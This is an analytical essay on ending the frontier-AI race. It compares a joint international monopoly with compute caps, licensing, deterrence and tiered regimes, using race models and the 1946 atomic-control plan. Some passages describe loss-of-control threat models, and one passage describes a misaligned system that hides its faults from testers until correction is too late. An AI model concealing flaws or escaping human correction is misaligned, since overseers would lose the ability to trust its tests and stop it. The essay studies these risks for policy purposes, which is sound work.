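# International Monopoly or Capped Competition: Choosing an End State for Advanced AI Development

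## The options and the tests for judging them

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, and the work of building them. A handful of companies do most of that work, chiefly in the United States and China. Several say they are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). Here, AGI means AI that can do essentially all economically useful cognitive work as well as skilled humans, though authors use different thresholds. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every cognitive field.

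Since 2023, researchers have proposed ending the race towards these systems by agreement between states. One group of plans would give frontier AI to a single jointly owned developer and ban everyone else from developing it. The other would allow several developers but restrain them all through a cap on computing power, common licences, or each state's fear that a rival would sabotage its bid for dominance.

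### Why states and firms race

A firm that slows down to make its systems safer puts itself at a competitive disadvantage, which Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) call a "safety tax" in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*. They argue that systems with more computing power and a direct internet connection are more capable and sell better, so competition favours developers who skip the precautions. Some company leaders race while saying in public that they fear the result. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, cite Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10 to 25 per cent. They also report that Elon Musk has explained his part in the race by saying he believes it would go on without him. If every developer reasons this way, none of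 them gains by stopping alone.

Governments reason about each other in much the same way. AGI might give whoever controls it a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough technological and military superiority to dominate every other state. If a rival might build AGI, building it first seems safest, whether or not the rival is actually trying. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) present this reasoning as a version of the prisoner's dilemma and argue against it. They doubt that the first AGI would bring domination, and point out that a state's own conduct affects whether its rival races.

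The pressure also changes how much risk officials will accept. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable chance of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), which cites this example, argues that fear of falling behind in an AI race could lead governments to tolerate a double-digit percentage risk of losing control. National law can only partly relieve this pressure. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) notes that opponents of regulation already appeal to national competitiveness, and that a badly run project abroad also harms people in other countries.

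### Loss of control, and control by too few

Loss of control means that AI systems pursue ends their makers did not intend and that people can no longer stop or correct them. The worry arises because an automated training process, not line-by-line programming, determines a model's behaviour. This process sets hundreds of billions or even trillions of numerical weights, and Scher and colleagues stress that nobody can adjust them by hand to give the model a chosen goal. Experts disagree widely about how dangerous this is. In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, 38 per cent of respondents at leading AI conferences gave at least a one-in-ten chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI comes to outperform humans at every task.

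Speed makes the problem worse. If AI systems took over all AI research and made it only ten times faster, a decade of development would fit into a year. Hendrycks and colleagues think people would then probably lose control, because they would have little time to notice a mistake and might not get a second attempt.

Control by too few people is a danger even if the AI obeys perfectly. A small group that controls a far superior system could use it to rule everyone else, and surveillance with such a system might make a dictatorship impossible to remove. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list this misuse separately from AI takeover because the two rest on different assumptions, so a reader can reject one and accept the other.

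Having fewer developers reduces haste but gives each one more power, so the obvious way to lessen one danger may worsen the other. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a research note, tentatively favours a jointly run project but lists concentration of power as a main concern.

### Training compute, and why chips are the point of control

A model learns by adjusting its weights as it processes vast amounts of data. Its training compute is the total number of calculations this takes, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of which is a single step such as an addition or a multiplication. People write these totals as powers of ten. 10²⁴ FLOP is a trillion trillion operations, and 10²⁵ FLOP is ten times as many. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train.

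Compute is one of three technical inputs to AI, along with data and algorithms, and the one governments can most easily control. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) gives four reasons. Large-scale training needs thousands of specialised chips in data centres that use a lot of power, so outsiders can detect it. Chips are physical objects, so a seller or government can withhold them, whereas anyone can copy an algorithm or a finished model. Inspectors can count chips and calculate what they can do. Finally, very few companies design the chips, fabricate them or build the machines used to make them, so controls at a few points reach most of the world's supply.

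Chips are an imperfect proxy for capability, which is what people fear. Better algorithms let a developer reach the same capability with less training compute. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance falls roughly tenfold every two years. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) argues that if an agreement controls only compute, progress continues through data and algorithms. Sastry and colleagues add that some narrow models could be dangerous even if they need little compute.

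### Five regimes and four laboratories

Suppose there are two rival states, Aldia and Boria, whose governments do not trust each other. Aldia is home to the laboratories Ash and Alder, and Boria to Birch and Beech. All four laboratories build frontier AI.

In a joint monopoly, several states own or oversee one developer, and only that developer may build frontier AI. Aldia and Boria would set it up together, and Ash, Alder, Birch and Beech would stop their own frontier training but could keep making narrower tools. The joint body might do the work in a single secure facility, as Hausenloy and colleagues propose, or hire one of the four as its contractor, as Forethought prefers.

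A compute cap is an agreed upper limit on training compute, or on the computing power that a developer may hold. All four laboratories stay in business and compete beneath the cap, and neither they nor the two governments may exceed it. Scher and colleagues would prohibit training above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring between 10²² and 10²⁴. Ash could then do a run of 10²¹ without telling anyone but would need permission for 10²³, and a run the size of DeepSeek-R1's would be illegal. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest the same 10²⁴ line for their monopoly, but under their proposal the monopoly itself may work above it.

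Under a licensing regime, a developer needs permission to train or release frontier models, which is granted on common safety and security conditions. No model is forbidden for its size alone, so Birch could train the largest model in the world if its tests and its protection against theft satisfied the inspectors. Alder, which has weak security, would have to wait. Because both countries apply the same conditions, Boria could not attract laboratories by offering laxer ones.

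Mutual deterrence depends on each state's ability to disrupt a rival's bid for AI dominance. Aldia holds Ash back, though no treaty requires it to, because it knows how Boria could respond. If Boria's intelligence service concluded that Ash was close to a system that would let Aldia dominate, Boria could corrupt the training run by hacking or, in the extreme, strike the data centre. Hendrycks and colleagues call this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction and believe that it already describes relations between the leading AI powers. For it to work, rivals must detect a dangerous project and respond before it can break out in secret, and *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) treats this condition as the regime's central difficulty.

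A tiered regime lets a joint laboratory work above a limit that binds national and private developers. Ash, Alder, Birch and Beech would all keep training up to the limit, but only a laboratory run jointly by Aldia and Boria would do research beyond it. *Taking control* (2023) combines a global compute cap with a joint laboratory of this sort. How much the regime differs from a joint monopoly depends on the limit. The four remain serious developers if it is near the frontier, but a low enough limit leaves them with old or narrow models, and the joint laboratory effectively has a monopoly.

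### Who stays inside

Critics of a joint monopoly often object to its ban on outsiders, the rule that only the permitted developers may build frontier AI, but caps, licences and tiered regimes need such a ban too. A cap that bound Aldia and Boria but not a company in a third country would move the frontier there. Licences are pointless if unlicensed developers may train whatever they like, and a tiered regime has to hold everyone except the joint laboratory to the limit. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, it might gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A pause by the United States and China without worldwide enforcement would last until the next closest developer caught up, probably in a couple of years.

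Only pure deterrence does without such a ban, since it relies on threats against states and doesn't restrict who may build advanced AI. Even its best-known advocates, Hendrycks and colleagues, pair it with strict controls to keep advanced chips and dangerous models away from terrorists and what they call rogue states. The regimes therefore differ mainly in whom they allow to build: one joint body, everyone who stays under a ceiling, everyone who passes an inspection, or some mixture.

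### Four tests

Verification burden is what inspectors must observe, and how reliably and intrusively they must observe it, before the parties will trust that others are keeping the rules. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) divides the technical part into locating the chips, confirming that known chips are not running a large training run, and confirming that the results of model tests are authentic. A regime that also restricts research has to monitor people too, through interviews and whistleblowers. The relevant evidence is a working method, ideally one tested against a party with something to hide, and some estimate of how much cheating it would miss.

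Access is a large part of the burden. In 2026, METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the assessors had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR's staff had at least seen that evidence, but inspectors from Boria might not get to see similar material inside Ash.

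The test of concentrated power is who could direct the strongest system under a regime, and who could stop them. It covers capture, in which one member, the staff, a contractor or an industry controls an institution against its stated purpose. Voting rules are weaker evidence than where the data centres are and who holds the model weights. Forethought proposes giving the leaders of every founding member a switch that shuts down the project's data centres, because the United States might otherwise outvote or ignore its partners and then seize the centres. The record of comparable bodies is also evidence, especially where a dominant member wanted something the rules forbade.

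Political feasibility depends on whether the governments that would have to sign have reason to, and whether their legislatures, militaries and companies would let them. Authors treat it differently. Forethought ranks it first among its requirements, Hausenloy and colleagues set it aside, and Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist. *International AI Institutions*, a literature review of 49 proposals for new bodies, warns that states now tend to extend existing norms and institutions rather than found new ones. The evidence of feasibility that should count most is ratified commitments, money and inspections that a state has already accepted. Statements of support should count less, even from the heads of laboratories, several of whom backed a voluntary slowdown in 2026 that President Trump opposed.

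A regime is durable if it keeps working as AI methods improve, governments change and members are tempted to leave. Past agreements offer evidence about the last two. Whether a regime can keep up with better methods depends on how fast the technology advances and how quickly the regime can revise its limits.

That pace was high in 2026, though estimates varied. METR found that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had been rising since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, cautions that the figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method, drops to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models, and rests mostly on tasks with clear answers. OpenAI's *Research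 acceleration* (2026) reports that its agents' estimated success rate on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23 to 46 per cent between March and October. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, takes internal data from OpenAI and Google as evidence that the real work tasks AI can handle are much shorter than the benchmark charts suggest. He may well be right about the level, but a success rate that doubles in seven months is still a poor basis for a limit that diplomats would need years to renegotiate.

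## Does ending the race require a single developer?

The idea that one shared developer is safer than several rivals under inspection dates from the first months of the atomic age. In January 1946 the US State Department's committee on atomic energy appointed five consultants, including the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, to work out how to control the technology internationally. They first tried to design a system of inspection, but within weeks had rejected it as the main safeguard. Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946), in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, concluded that an international body had to own and carry out the dangerous work itself. The report is better known as the Acheson-Lilienthal report, after the chairmen of the committee and of the consultants.

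The argument for a joint monopoly on frontier AI is similar. Its proponents argue that rival developers cut safety to win, and that neither promises nor inspectors can restrain them while each keeps its own programme. On this view, the developers must give up the dangerous work. Because someone must still do it, a single joint body should, backed by an authority strong enough to stop everyone else. A reader can accept some of these steps without accepting them all.

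### Why the consultants gave up on inspection

Making nuclear fuel for power stations involves most of the same steps as making bombs. If a treaty bans only the bombs, inspectors have to judge what a lawful plant is for, and its owner can change its purpose later. Barnard and colleagues cited an estimate that a single uranium-separation plant would need 300 inspectors, who would have to check people as well as instruments. The inspectors would also have to know as much as the operators, because they could not search for a factory that worked on a principle they had never heard of. But good scientists would not want to spend their careers looking for other people's bad faith. Every inspection would also be an open sign of doubt about the host country's word, and suspicion between governments would itself give each of them a reason to start a secret programme.

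The 1946 Acheson-Lilienthal Report proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would control the world's uranium and thorium. Only the Authority would be allowed to mine them, make bomb-grade material or research atomic explosives. A uranium mine run by anyone else would be illegal, so inspectors would only have to find it, not prove what the owner meant to do with the uranium. The Authority's staff would recognise new methods of cheating because they would be doing leading research themselves.

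The monopoly covered only the dangerous steps. Governments and companies could run research reactors and some power stations under licence, using "denatured" fuel that the consultants believed nobody could easily turn into a weapon. They expected roughly half of all atomic power to end up outside the monopoly. However, denaturing of that kind is not technically possible, as Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) point out in *International Control of Powerful Technology*. Oppenheimer and his colleagues had warned that the line between safe and dangerous work would move, but this error meant that part of it was in the wrong place from the start.

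Peaceful and dangerous work overlap in AI, as they did in atomic energy. The advantage of making any mine outside the joint body illegal carries over less well, because uranium had few other uses in 1946, whereas the chips that train frontier models also serve millions of ordinary customers. Unless the joint body owned every large data centre in the world, inspectors would still have to determine what lawful data centres were doing, which is close to the task the consultants thought hopeless.

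Like an illegal mine, a violation of a compute cap is also fairly easy to recognize. If nobody may train above 10²⁴ FLOP, a run of 10²⁵ is a violation whatever its purpose. This clarity comes from the flat prohibition, regardless of who, if anyone, may exceed the cap. Violations are harder to recognize under a licensing regime, because inspectors must judge how carefully a permitted developer is working.

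### What became of the plan

Bernard Baruch, the financier who represented the United States on the UN Atomic Energy Commission, presented a harder version in June 1946. He wanted to end the Security Council veto on atomic matters and threaten violators with swift punishment, possibly including atomic attack. He also wanted an early survey of Soviet resources, so the Soviet Union would have disclosed secrets while the United States kept its bombs and could still walk away. Within days, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed instead to ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months. His plan kept the veto and left each country to punish its own violators. In December, ten delegations voted for Baruch's plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which was understood as a veto.

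Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined". The two governments had conflicting interests around the world and had grown more distrustful of each other since early 1945. By the middle of 1946, in their account, Washington was negotiating only for propaganda, and Moscow wanted publicity and information about the American programme. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949. Between 1947 and 1959, the two countries' combined arsenals grew from fewer than 20 warheads to more than 10,000.

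Gromyko's ban involved no monopoly and failed in the same negotiations as the proposed Authority, so monopoly may not have been the obstacle. Signore Galilei's blog post *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) roughly concludes that monopoly was too ambitious, and suggests that partial, targeted enforcement may be far more feasible, citing the weaker International Atomic Energy Agency of 1957. But the partial measures came after the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain all had the bomb, so they are better evidence about limiting the spread of a technology than about stopping its leaders from racing. The Authority never operated, so its failure to win agreement is not evidence about whether it would have worked.

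Zaidi and Dafoe add that this is a single case, that one large shock might have changed its outcome, and that AI differs from atomic technology in ways that mostly make control harder. Private companies build AI, it already has uses across the economy, and the risk of an AI accident is less obvious than the danger of a bomb that can destroy a city. A state gains little from more warheads once it can reliably retaliate, but Zaidi and Dafoe see no similar plateau for AI. On the other hand, they think today's great powers know more about each other and have more compatible economic systems.

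### From one authority to one developer

The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes the most general argument for central control. In *What is a Singleton?* (2006), he defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent threats to its own supremacy and to control the major features of its domain. Such an agency could stop an arms race because no rival would be outside its control. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls are beneficial or mixed, but a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom hypothesises that if research continues, humanity will at some point acquire capabilities that make its devastation extremely likely, unless it leaves what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. In that condition, states cannot reliably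 police individuals, the world cannot reliably restrain states, and people have many different motives, some of them destructive. His remedy consists largely of far better preventive policing and global governance.

Neither paper requires a single developer. A singleton might be a democratic world government or a dictatorship, and Bostrom allows that even a strong set of global moral codes could count if it included provisions for its own enforcement. Such an authority could own the only frontier laboratory, license ten laboratories, or forbid frontier development.

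The argument for a single authority supports a single developer only if we also assume that somebody must build frontier AI. Without that premise, the same reasoning supports banning everyone from building it. An advocate might defend the premise by citing the benefits of frontier AI, the need to stay ahead of cheats, or the consultants' point that inspectors who do no research soon fall behind.

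### A model of the race

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small mathematical model of the claim that rivals cut safety. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. Only the winner builds the AI, and the probability that it avoids a disaster equals its safety level. A winner with a safety level of 0.7 therefore has a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

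Each team gets 1 if it succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 minus its enmity if a rival succeeds. A team with enmity 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with enmity 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that Ash, in Aldia, leads Birch, in Boria, by 0.2 and that both know it. If Ash chooses safety level *s*, Birch can win only by dropping below *s* − 0.2, and *s* − 0.2 is then roughly what Birch can expect to gain. If Birch lets Ash win, it can expect (1 − *e*) × *s*, where *e* is the enmity. Birch has no reason to undercut Ash as long as *s* − 0.2 is no greater than (1 − *e*) × *s*, which simplifies to *s* ≤ 0.2/*e*. Ash wants to be as safe as it can without losing, so it goes exactly to that limit. In general:

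**leader's safety level = lead ÷ enmity, up to a maximum of 1**

When enmity is 1, Ash chooses 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80 per cent. If enmity falls to 0.4, Ash chooses 0.5. To win, Birch would have to drop to 0.3, which is no more than it expects from conceding (0.6 × 0.5), so it concedes.

The paper also gives the average risk when each team's capability is random. If capabilities range as widely as the safety scale and enmity is 1, the risk of disaster is 67 per cent with two teams and 83 per cent with five. Halving the enmity among the five teams lowers the risk to 67 per cent, about the same effect as removing three of them. Two well-matched enemies are still very dangerous in this model, so a merger that leaves even one rival outside would leave much of the risk in place.

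### Two ways out

Armstrong and colleagues suggest merging teams, and making agreements that would let teams move away from the outcome that individual self-interest produces. They don't calculate the results for a single developer or an enforced minimum, but both follow easily from their assumptions.

If Birch is removed from the race, Ash cannot lose. Its expected gain then equals its own safety level, so it chooses 1 and there is no disaster. If Birch stays in but neither developer may go below a safety level of 0.5, Ash can choose 0.7 with a lead of 0.2, because Birch could beat it only by dropping below 0.5. A minimum of 0.8 is enough to let Ash choose full safety.

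| Case (Ash leads by 0.2) | Enmity | Ash's safety level | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open race | 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| Open race | 0.4 | 0.5 | 50% |
| Both bound by a floor of 0.5 | 1 | 0.7 | 30% |
| Both bound by a floor of 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 0% |
| No rival | any | 1 | 0% |

So the model gives no reason to prefer monopoly to common rules, but it does show why voluntary rules are fragile. At enmity 0.4, a pact to choose full safety would double each side's expected payoff, from 0.5 to 1 for Ash and from 0.3 to 0.6 for Birch. But if Ash keeps the pact, Birch can lower its safety to just below 0.8, win, and expect almost 0.8, so someone has to enforce the pact. At enmity 1, a safe victory for Ash is worth 0 to Birch, so the pact gives Birch nothing and Boria would have no reason to sign.

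Joint ownership could help with that last difficulty. If Aldia and Boria both own whatever the joint laboratory produces, its success is worth much more to Boria than Ash's success would be, which in effect lowers enmity. Sharing the proceeds among several licensed developers would also lower it, though Boria might reasonably trust a share of the laboratory more than a promise of future payments.

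The model's assumptions also favor a monopoly. A sole developer is never impatient or careless, and nobody is harmed if the developer uses a perfectly safe system to dominate everyone else.

### What later models change

In the 2013 model, whoever scores highest always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds an element of chance to the outcome. Its decisiveness parameter, *m*, sets how reliably a lead in performance produces victory. With a lead of 0.2, the leader wins 55 per cent of the time when *m* is 1 and 98 per cent of the time when *m* is 20. As *m* grows without limit, the paper's solution for two states that know each other's capability converges on the formula above.

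Races are generally more dangerous when small leads decide them, because cutting a corner then greatly improves the chance of winning. The atomic bomb shows how small leads can come to matter more as the work becomes predictable. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ran from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in rival countries were still publishing their results. By 1942 the Americans could forecast the remaining work quite well, and they raced. If using more compute now improves capability fairly predictably, the race to build frontier AI is probably one of the more dangerous ones.

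The two models also differ on whether rivals should know how they compare, which matters for any regime with inspectors. Armstrong and colleagues found that, at maximum enmity, the race is more dangerous if everyone knows everyone's capability than if each team knows only its own. Emery-Xu and colleagues confirm this when the race is decisive and enmity high, but find that openness makes the race safer when luck matters more. In one simulation the switch comes at *m* = 6. A state that learns it is far behind may stop competing, while one that learns it is close may abandon its precautions.

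Their missile example shows how a lack of openness can speed up a race. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted of mass-producing long-range missiles, and the US Air Force believed that the Soviets were far ahead. The United States built fast, and by 1961 it had 40 missiles to the Soviet Union's 4. Inspectors reporting the real number might have prevented some of that buildup. But openness can also start a race. The 1957 launch of the Sputnik satellite showed publicly that the Soviets were slightly ahead, and it set off the space race.

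One of their extensions gives some support for reducing the number of developers. In the basic model only the winner can cause a disaster, but real laboratories run risky systems throughout a race. When the loser can also cause a disaster, both sides take fewer precautions, because each bears the risks of the other's choices. If both contribute equally to the danger, enmity is 1 and neither knows its own capability, they choose half the safety level they would choose in the basic model, unless that level was already the maximum.

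Other work suggests that rivals can sometimes hold back without merging. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) finds that a lagging state usually avoids risky technology until it catches up, unless it is both very hostile and close behind. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes a bargain in which the laggard gives up one line of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Both sides can prefer to keep this bargain without an outside enforcer, but when the rewards of being first are high, it works only if the gap between them is neither too wide nor too narrow.

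*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) questions whether states are in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by racing whatever the other does. It describes the race to superintelligence as a trust dilemma, in which each side would prefer mutual restraint even to racing alone, and races only for fear that the other will. It argues that a state that believes superintelligence would be decisive must also expect that its rivals will consider war to stop it, and that winning would put its control of the system, or its own democracy, at risk. If this is right, Aldia and Boria need credible assurance about each other more than they need a shared laboratory. The paper and the 2013 model differ on whether Birch is tempted to cheat. Birch gains from undercutting Ash only if it thinks a hurried victory will probably go well. Some governments and companies do seem to think so,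 and one of them would be enough to undermine mutual restraint.

Young (2025), in *Who's Driving?*, goes further and claims to prove that several AGI developers can sustain cooperation if verification is affordable and the threat of punishment is credible. The argument is that developers interact repeatedly, so a cheat gains today but loses the benefits of cooperation in every later round. This describes trade disputes reasonably well, but it fits AGI badly if cheating gives a developer so large an advantage that nobody can then punish it. The proof is also only a sketch, and it relies on a theorem for perfect monitoring, although Young assumes that an audit catches a cheat only 80 per cent of the time. In a preliminary paper, *The Tragedy of Productivity*, Dasdan (2025) doubts that repeated interaction can restrain AI developers at all and argues that only a change in the structure of competition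 would work. Either a joint monopoly or an enforced cap would be such a change.

### The ban does the work

This suggests an objection to the whole case for monopoly, which is that any authority able to protect a joint laboratory's position could also enforce a cap. Protecting that position requires inspectors who can find a forbidden training run anywhere in the world and governments willing to stop it. Under the 10²⁴ FLOP limit that Hausenloy and colleagues propose for MAGIC, inspectors must keep Ash, Alder, Birch, Beech and everyone else below the line. They would have the same job under a universal cap at 10²⁴, except that no laboratory would be exempt. The monopoly is therefore not needed to stop the race if the ban works, and it has competitors again if the ban fails.

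On this view, the joint laboratory is optional. It would let people pursue the benefits of more advanced AI and keep a team of experts at the frontier to advise the inspectors. It would also create an institution with more powerful systems than anyone else has.

The usual reply is that developers with permitted programmes can break out. Breakout time is how long a developer takes to get the forbidden system after deciding to break the rules, and the other parties have to notice and respond within that time. Four laboratories that train lawfully every month have practised teams, working code and large clusters of chips, so any of them could break out faster than a laboratory starting again from nothing. A developer could also use a large permitted training run to hide a forbidden one.

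How much a monopoly lengthens that interval depends partly on how much hardware Ash keeps. Suppose that a dangerous system takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train. A data centre that delivers 10²⁴ FLOP a day could train it in 100 days, and one that delivers 10²² a day would need about 27 years. If Ash has the larger data centre, a universal cap of 10²⁴ FLOP per run, with no limit on hardware, would leave it 100 days from breakout. A joint monopoly that let Ash keep the same data centre to serve customers would add the time needed to bring a team back together, which might be only weeks in the first year, when the former staff still lived nearby, and much longer after a decade. To gain more time, the parties would have to limit the chips in national and private hands, which they could also do under a cap.

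A better argument for monopoly comes from the race models. A cap tends to bunch developers just below the limit, and inspectors' reports would show each developer how close the others are. If enforcement then failed, the race would resume between rivals who knew they were closely matched, and the formula gives its worst results in that situation. With a lead of 0.05 and enmity 1, for example, the leader's safety level is 0.05. A joint laboratory far ahead of everyone else would give outsiders much less reason to race, at least while its members stayed together.

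If the members fell out, however, the position could reverse quickly. Barnard and colleagues saw the same danger with the Atomic Development Authority. They doubted that it could defend its plants against a host government, so they proposed spreading plants and stockpiles across several countries to keep one country's seizure from putting the others at a disadvantage. A similar arrangement for AI might give Aldia and Boria each a copy of the model weights and a data centre able to run them. That would remove much of the reward for a sudden seizure. It would also leave both countries with the most advanced system in the world, and almost no lead over each other, on the day the partnership ended.

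## Designing a joint monopoly

A joint laboratory can stop to check its work much more easily when it is far ahead of its rivals. Two published designs try to secure that freedom in opposite ways. Hausenloy and colleagues propose the Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC), a safety laboratory that a worldwide moratorium would shield from competition. The philosopher William MacAskill set out "Intelsat for AGI" in January 2026 for Forethought, a research organisation. He models the project on Intelsat, the body that built the first global satellite communications network. The project's members would pay for much larger training runs than companies would otherwise attempt.

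### What the monopoly is for

MAGIC's staff would begin with models about as capable as GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, and redesign them until they could prove them safe at that level. They would then slowly build more capable models. If they could not prove safety, they would stop and wait for a breakthrough, and this pause could last as long as the moratorium held. Hausenloy and colleagues want this control before and during training because a system might improve quickly before anyone had tested the finished model.

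MacAskill worries most about an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems take over AI research and progress becomes extremely fast. He wants the developer to be able to slow down during it, and thinks that even a few months' pause could be hugely valuable. A monopoly would also make the model weights easier to protect and let the developer delay or forbid the most dangerous uses.

To gain those months, he would combine a ban with training runs perhaps 3 or 10 times larger than would otherwise happen. The project would fund these runs so that it was decisively ahead when caution mattered most. He accepts that this would bring AGI sooner. He thinks AIs will eventually do much of the safety work, so extra time is worth more once those AIs exist. He would like the project to start fairly soon, because on current trends the largest training run will cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade,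 and governments would probably balk at paying ten times that.

Ho and colleagues cite a tenfold gain in efficiency every two years. At that rate, rivals would need about two years of better methods to match a run ten times larger than their own, and about one year to match a run three times larger. If rivals also triple their compute every year, those leads shrink to about twelve months and six months, respectively. The lead of months that MacAskill hopes for is therefore plausible, provided that nobody steals the weights. The estimate stops being useful once AI does the research, because a follower's methods might then improve much faster too.

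A lead of months may not be enough, however. Daniel Kokotajlo, whose team wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, argues that developers will probably have to halt several times on the way to superintelligence and redo some training runs (80,000 Hours, *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, 2026). A misaligned system could also hide its faults until it was too late to correct them, so passing its tests would not show that it was safe to end the pause. If he is right, a six-month lead might cover only the first halt.

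MAGIC has no such time limit, but its staff would deliberately stay at an old level of capability, so a secret project that broke the moratorium could overtake them. MacAskill's project would be more likely to stay ahead of a violator, but it would also reach the dangerous systems earlier. The choice between them therefore depends largely on how much one trusts the ban to hold.

### Who founds it

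Hausenloy and colleagues suggest that powerful states such as the United States and China could champion MAGIC with an initial group of supporters and credibly promise that every other country may join. The United States and a few other countries that oversee most frontier work might begin with national moratoriums, which a treaty would later extend. In the example of the two rivals, Aldia and Boria could both be founders. Hausenloy and colleagues deliberately leave aside how to persuade them.

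MacAskill, who puts feasibility first, proposes a shorter list of nine founders. Five are the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence as the "Five Eyes". The other four are the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which supply essential parts of the chip industry. A small group of democracies would form a coalition first, to bargain with Washington together. Taiwan would not be a founder, because leaving it out might make China more likely to take part, but Taiwan could invest under the name Chinese Taipei.

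China could join and buy equity, but not as a founder, because MacAskill presumes that the United States would refuse to found the project with it. China, the most likely competitor, would therefore have to choose between joining as a junior member and staying out. MacAskill admits that the founding group is unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population, but argues that it may be the only feasible way to get any meaningful international control over AGI.

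Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) argues that if AI progress were fast enough, the first project to build AGI might become a de facto world government, so its founders' politics would matter a great deal. The note cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64 per cent of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern. In the countries most likely to take part in a project, the figure was 31 per cent.

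This is a reasonable argument against giving authoritarian governments votes, but it gives Boria no reason to stop training. If Boria's leaders believed that Aldia's laboratory might end up governing the world, they would have a strong reason to continue. The note acknowledges that excluded countries might steal weights, cut corners on safety or attack data centres, and proposes to dissuade them with large benefits and credible guarantees of their sovereignty.

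A project could also start without the United States or China. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) proposes a partnership of "bridge powers", countries other than these two AI leaders, and cites Airbus as a precedent. But European governments created Airbus to compete with Boeing. A similar partnership would add another frontier developer, and it could hardly enforce a ban on the United States and China.

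### What outsiders may not do

Both designs define the ban mainly by training compute. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest two thresholds for MAGIC. National authorities would have to monitor and audit any run above the lower one, and only MAGIC could train above the higher one. Governments would order cloud providers to block the largest runs. According to the paper, this would need no new domestic monitoring, because providers already track the size of runs for business reasons. Members would also track chips, and would withhold chips, chip designs and chipmaking equipment from countries that refused to sign or broke the rules.

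As methods improved, members would have to lower the limit. At the rate Ho and colleagues cite, a limit set at 10²⁴ FLOP in 2023 would have to fall to about 3 × 10²² by 2026 to keep the same capabilities out of reach. The proposal exempts narrow tools, such as those for medical imaging or fraud detection, but a falling limit would bring more and more ordinary developers under the ban.

The exemption for MAGIC is also open to question. If the reason for the ban is that nobody knows how to build AGI safely, an international staff doesn't know either. Under the proposal, MAGIC would go no further until it had proof of safety, but this depends on its managers following the rule, because a limit on compute would no longer restrain them.

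MacAskill's draft treaty sets the threshold at 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousand times MAGIC's and about 250 times the estimated compute of DeepSeek-R1. Part of the difference from MAGIC reflects the growth of frontier models between 2023 and 2026. Members could exceed the threshold with the project's approval if its overseers verified that the new model would not be able to meaningfully automate AI research. The project could change the threshold later, which would let a monopolist set the limit on its potential competitors.

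In Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development*, MacAskill argues for a narrower ban. A blanket ban would stop dangerous systems but also helpful ones, such as AI for forecasting, policy advice or negotiating treaties. He would therefore reserve training runs for the project only if they are both very large and aimed at automating AI research or at other potentially catastrophic abilities, such as designing pathogens. Alder could still train an enormous forecasting model and sell it. This is his main reply to the objection that a monopoly would stifle innovation. He also expects outsiders to have less reason to race if they can buy many advanced systems.

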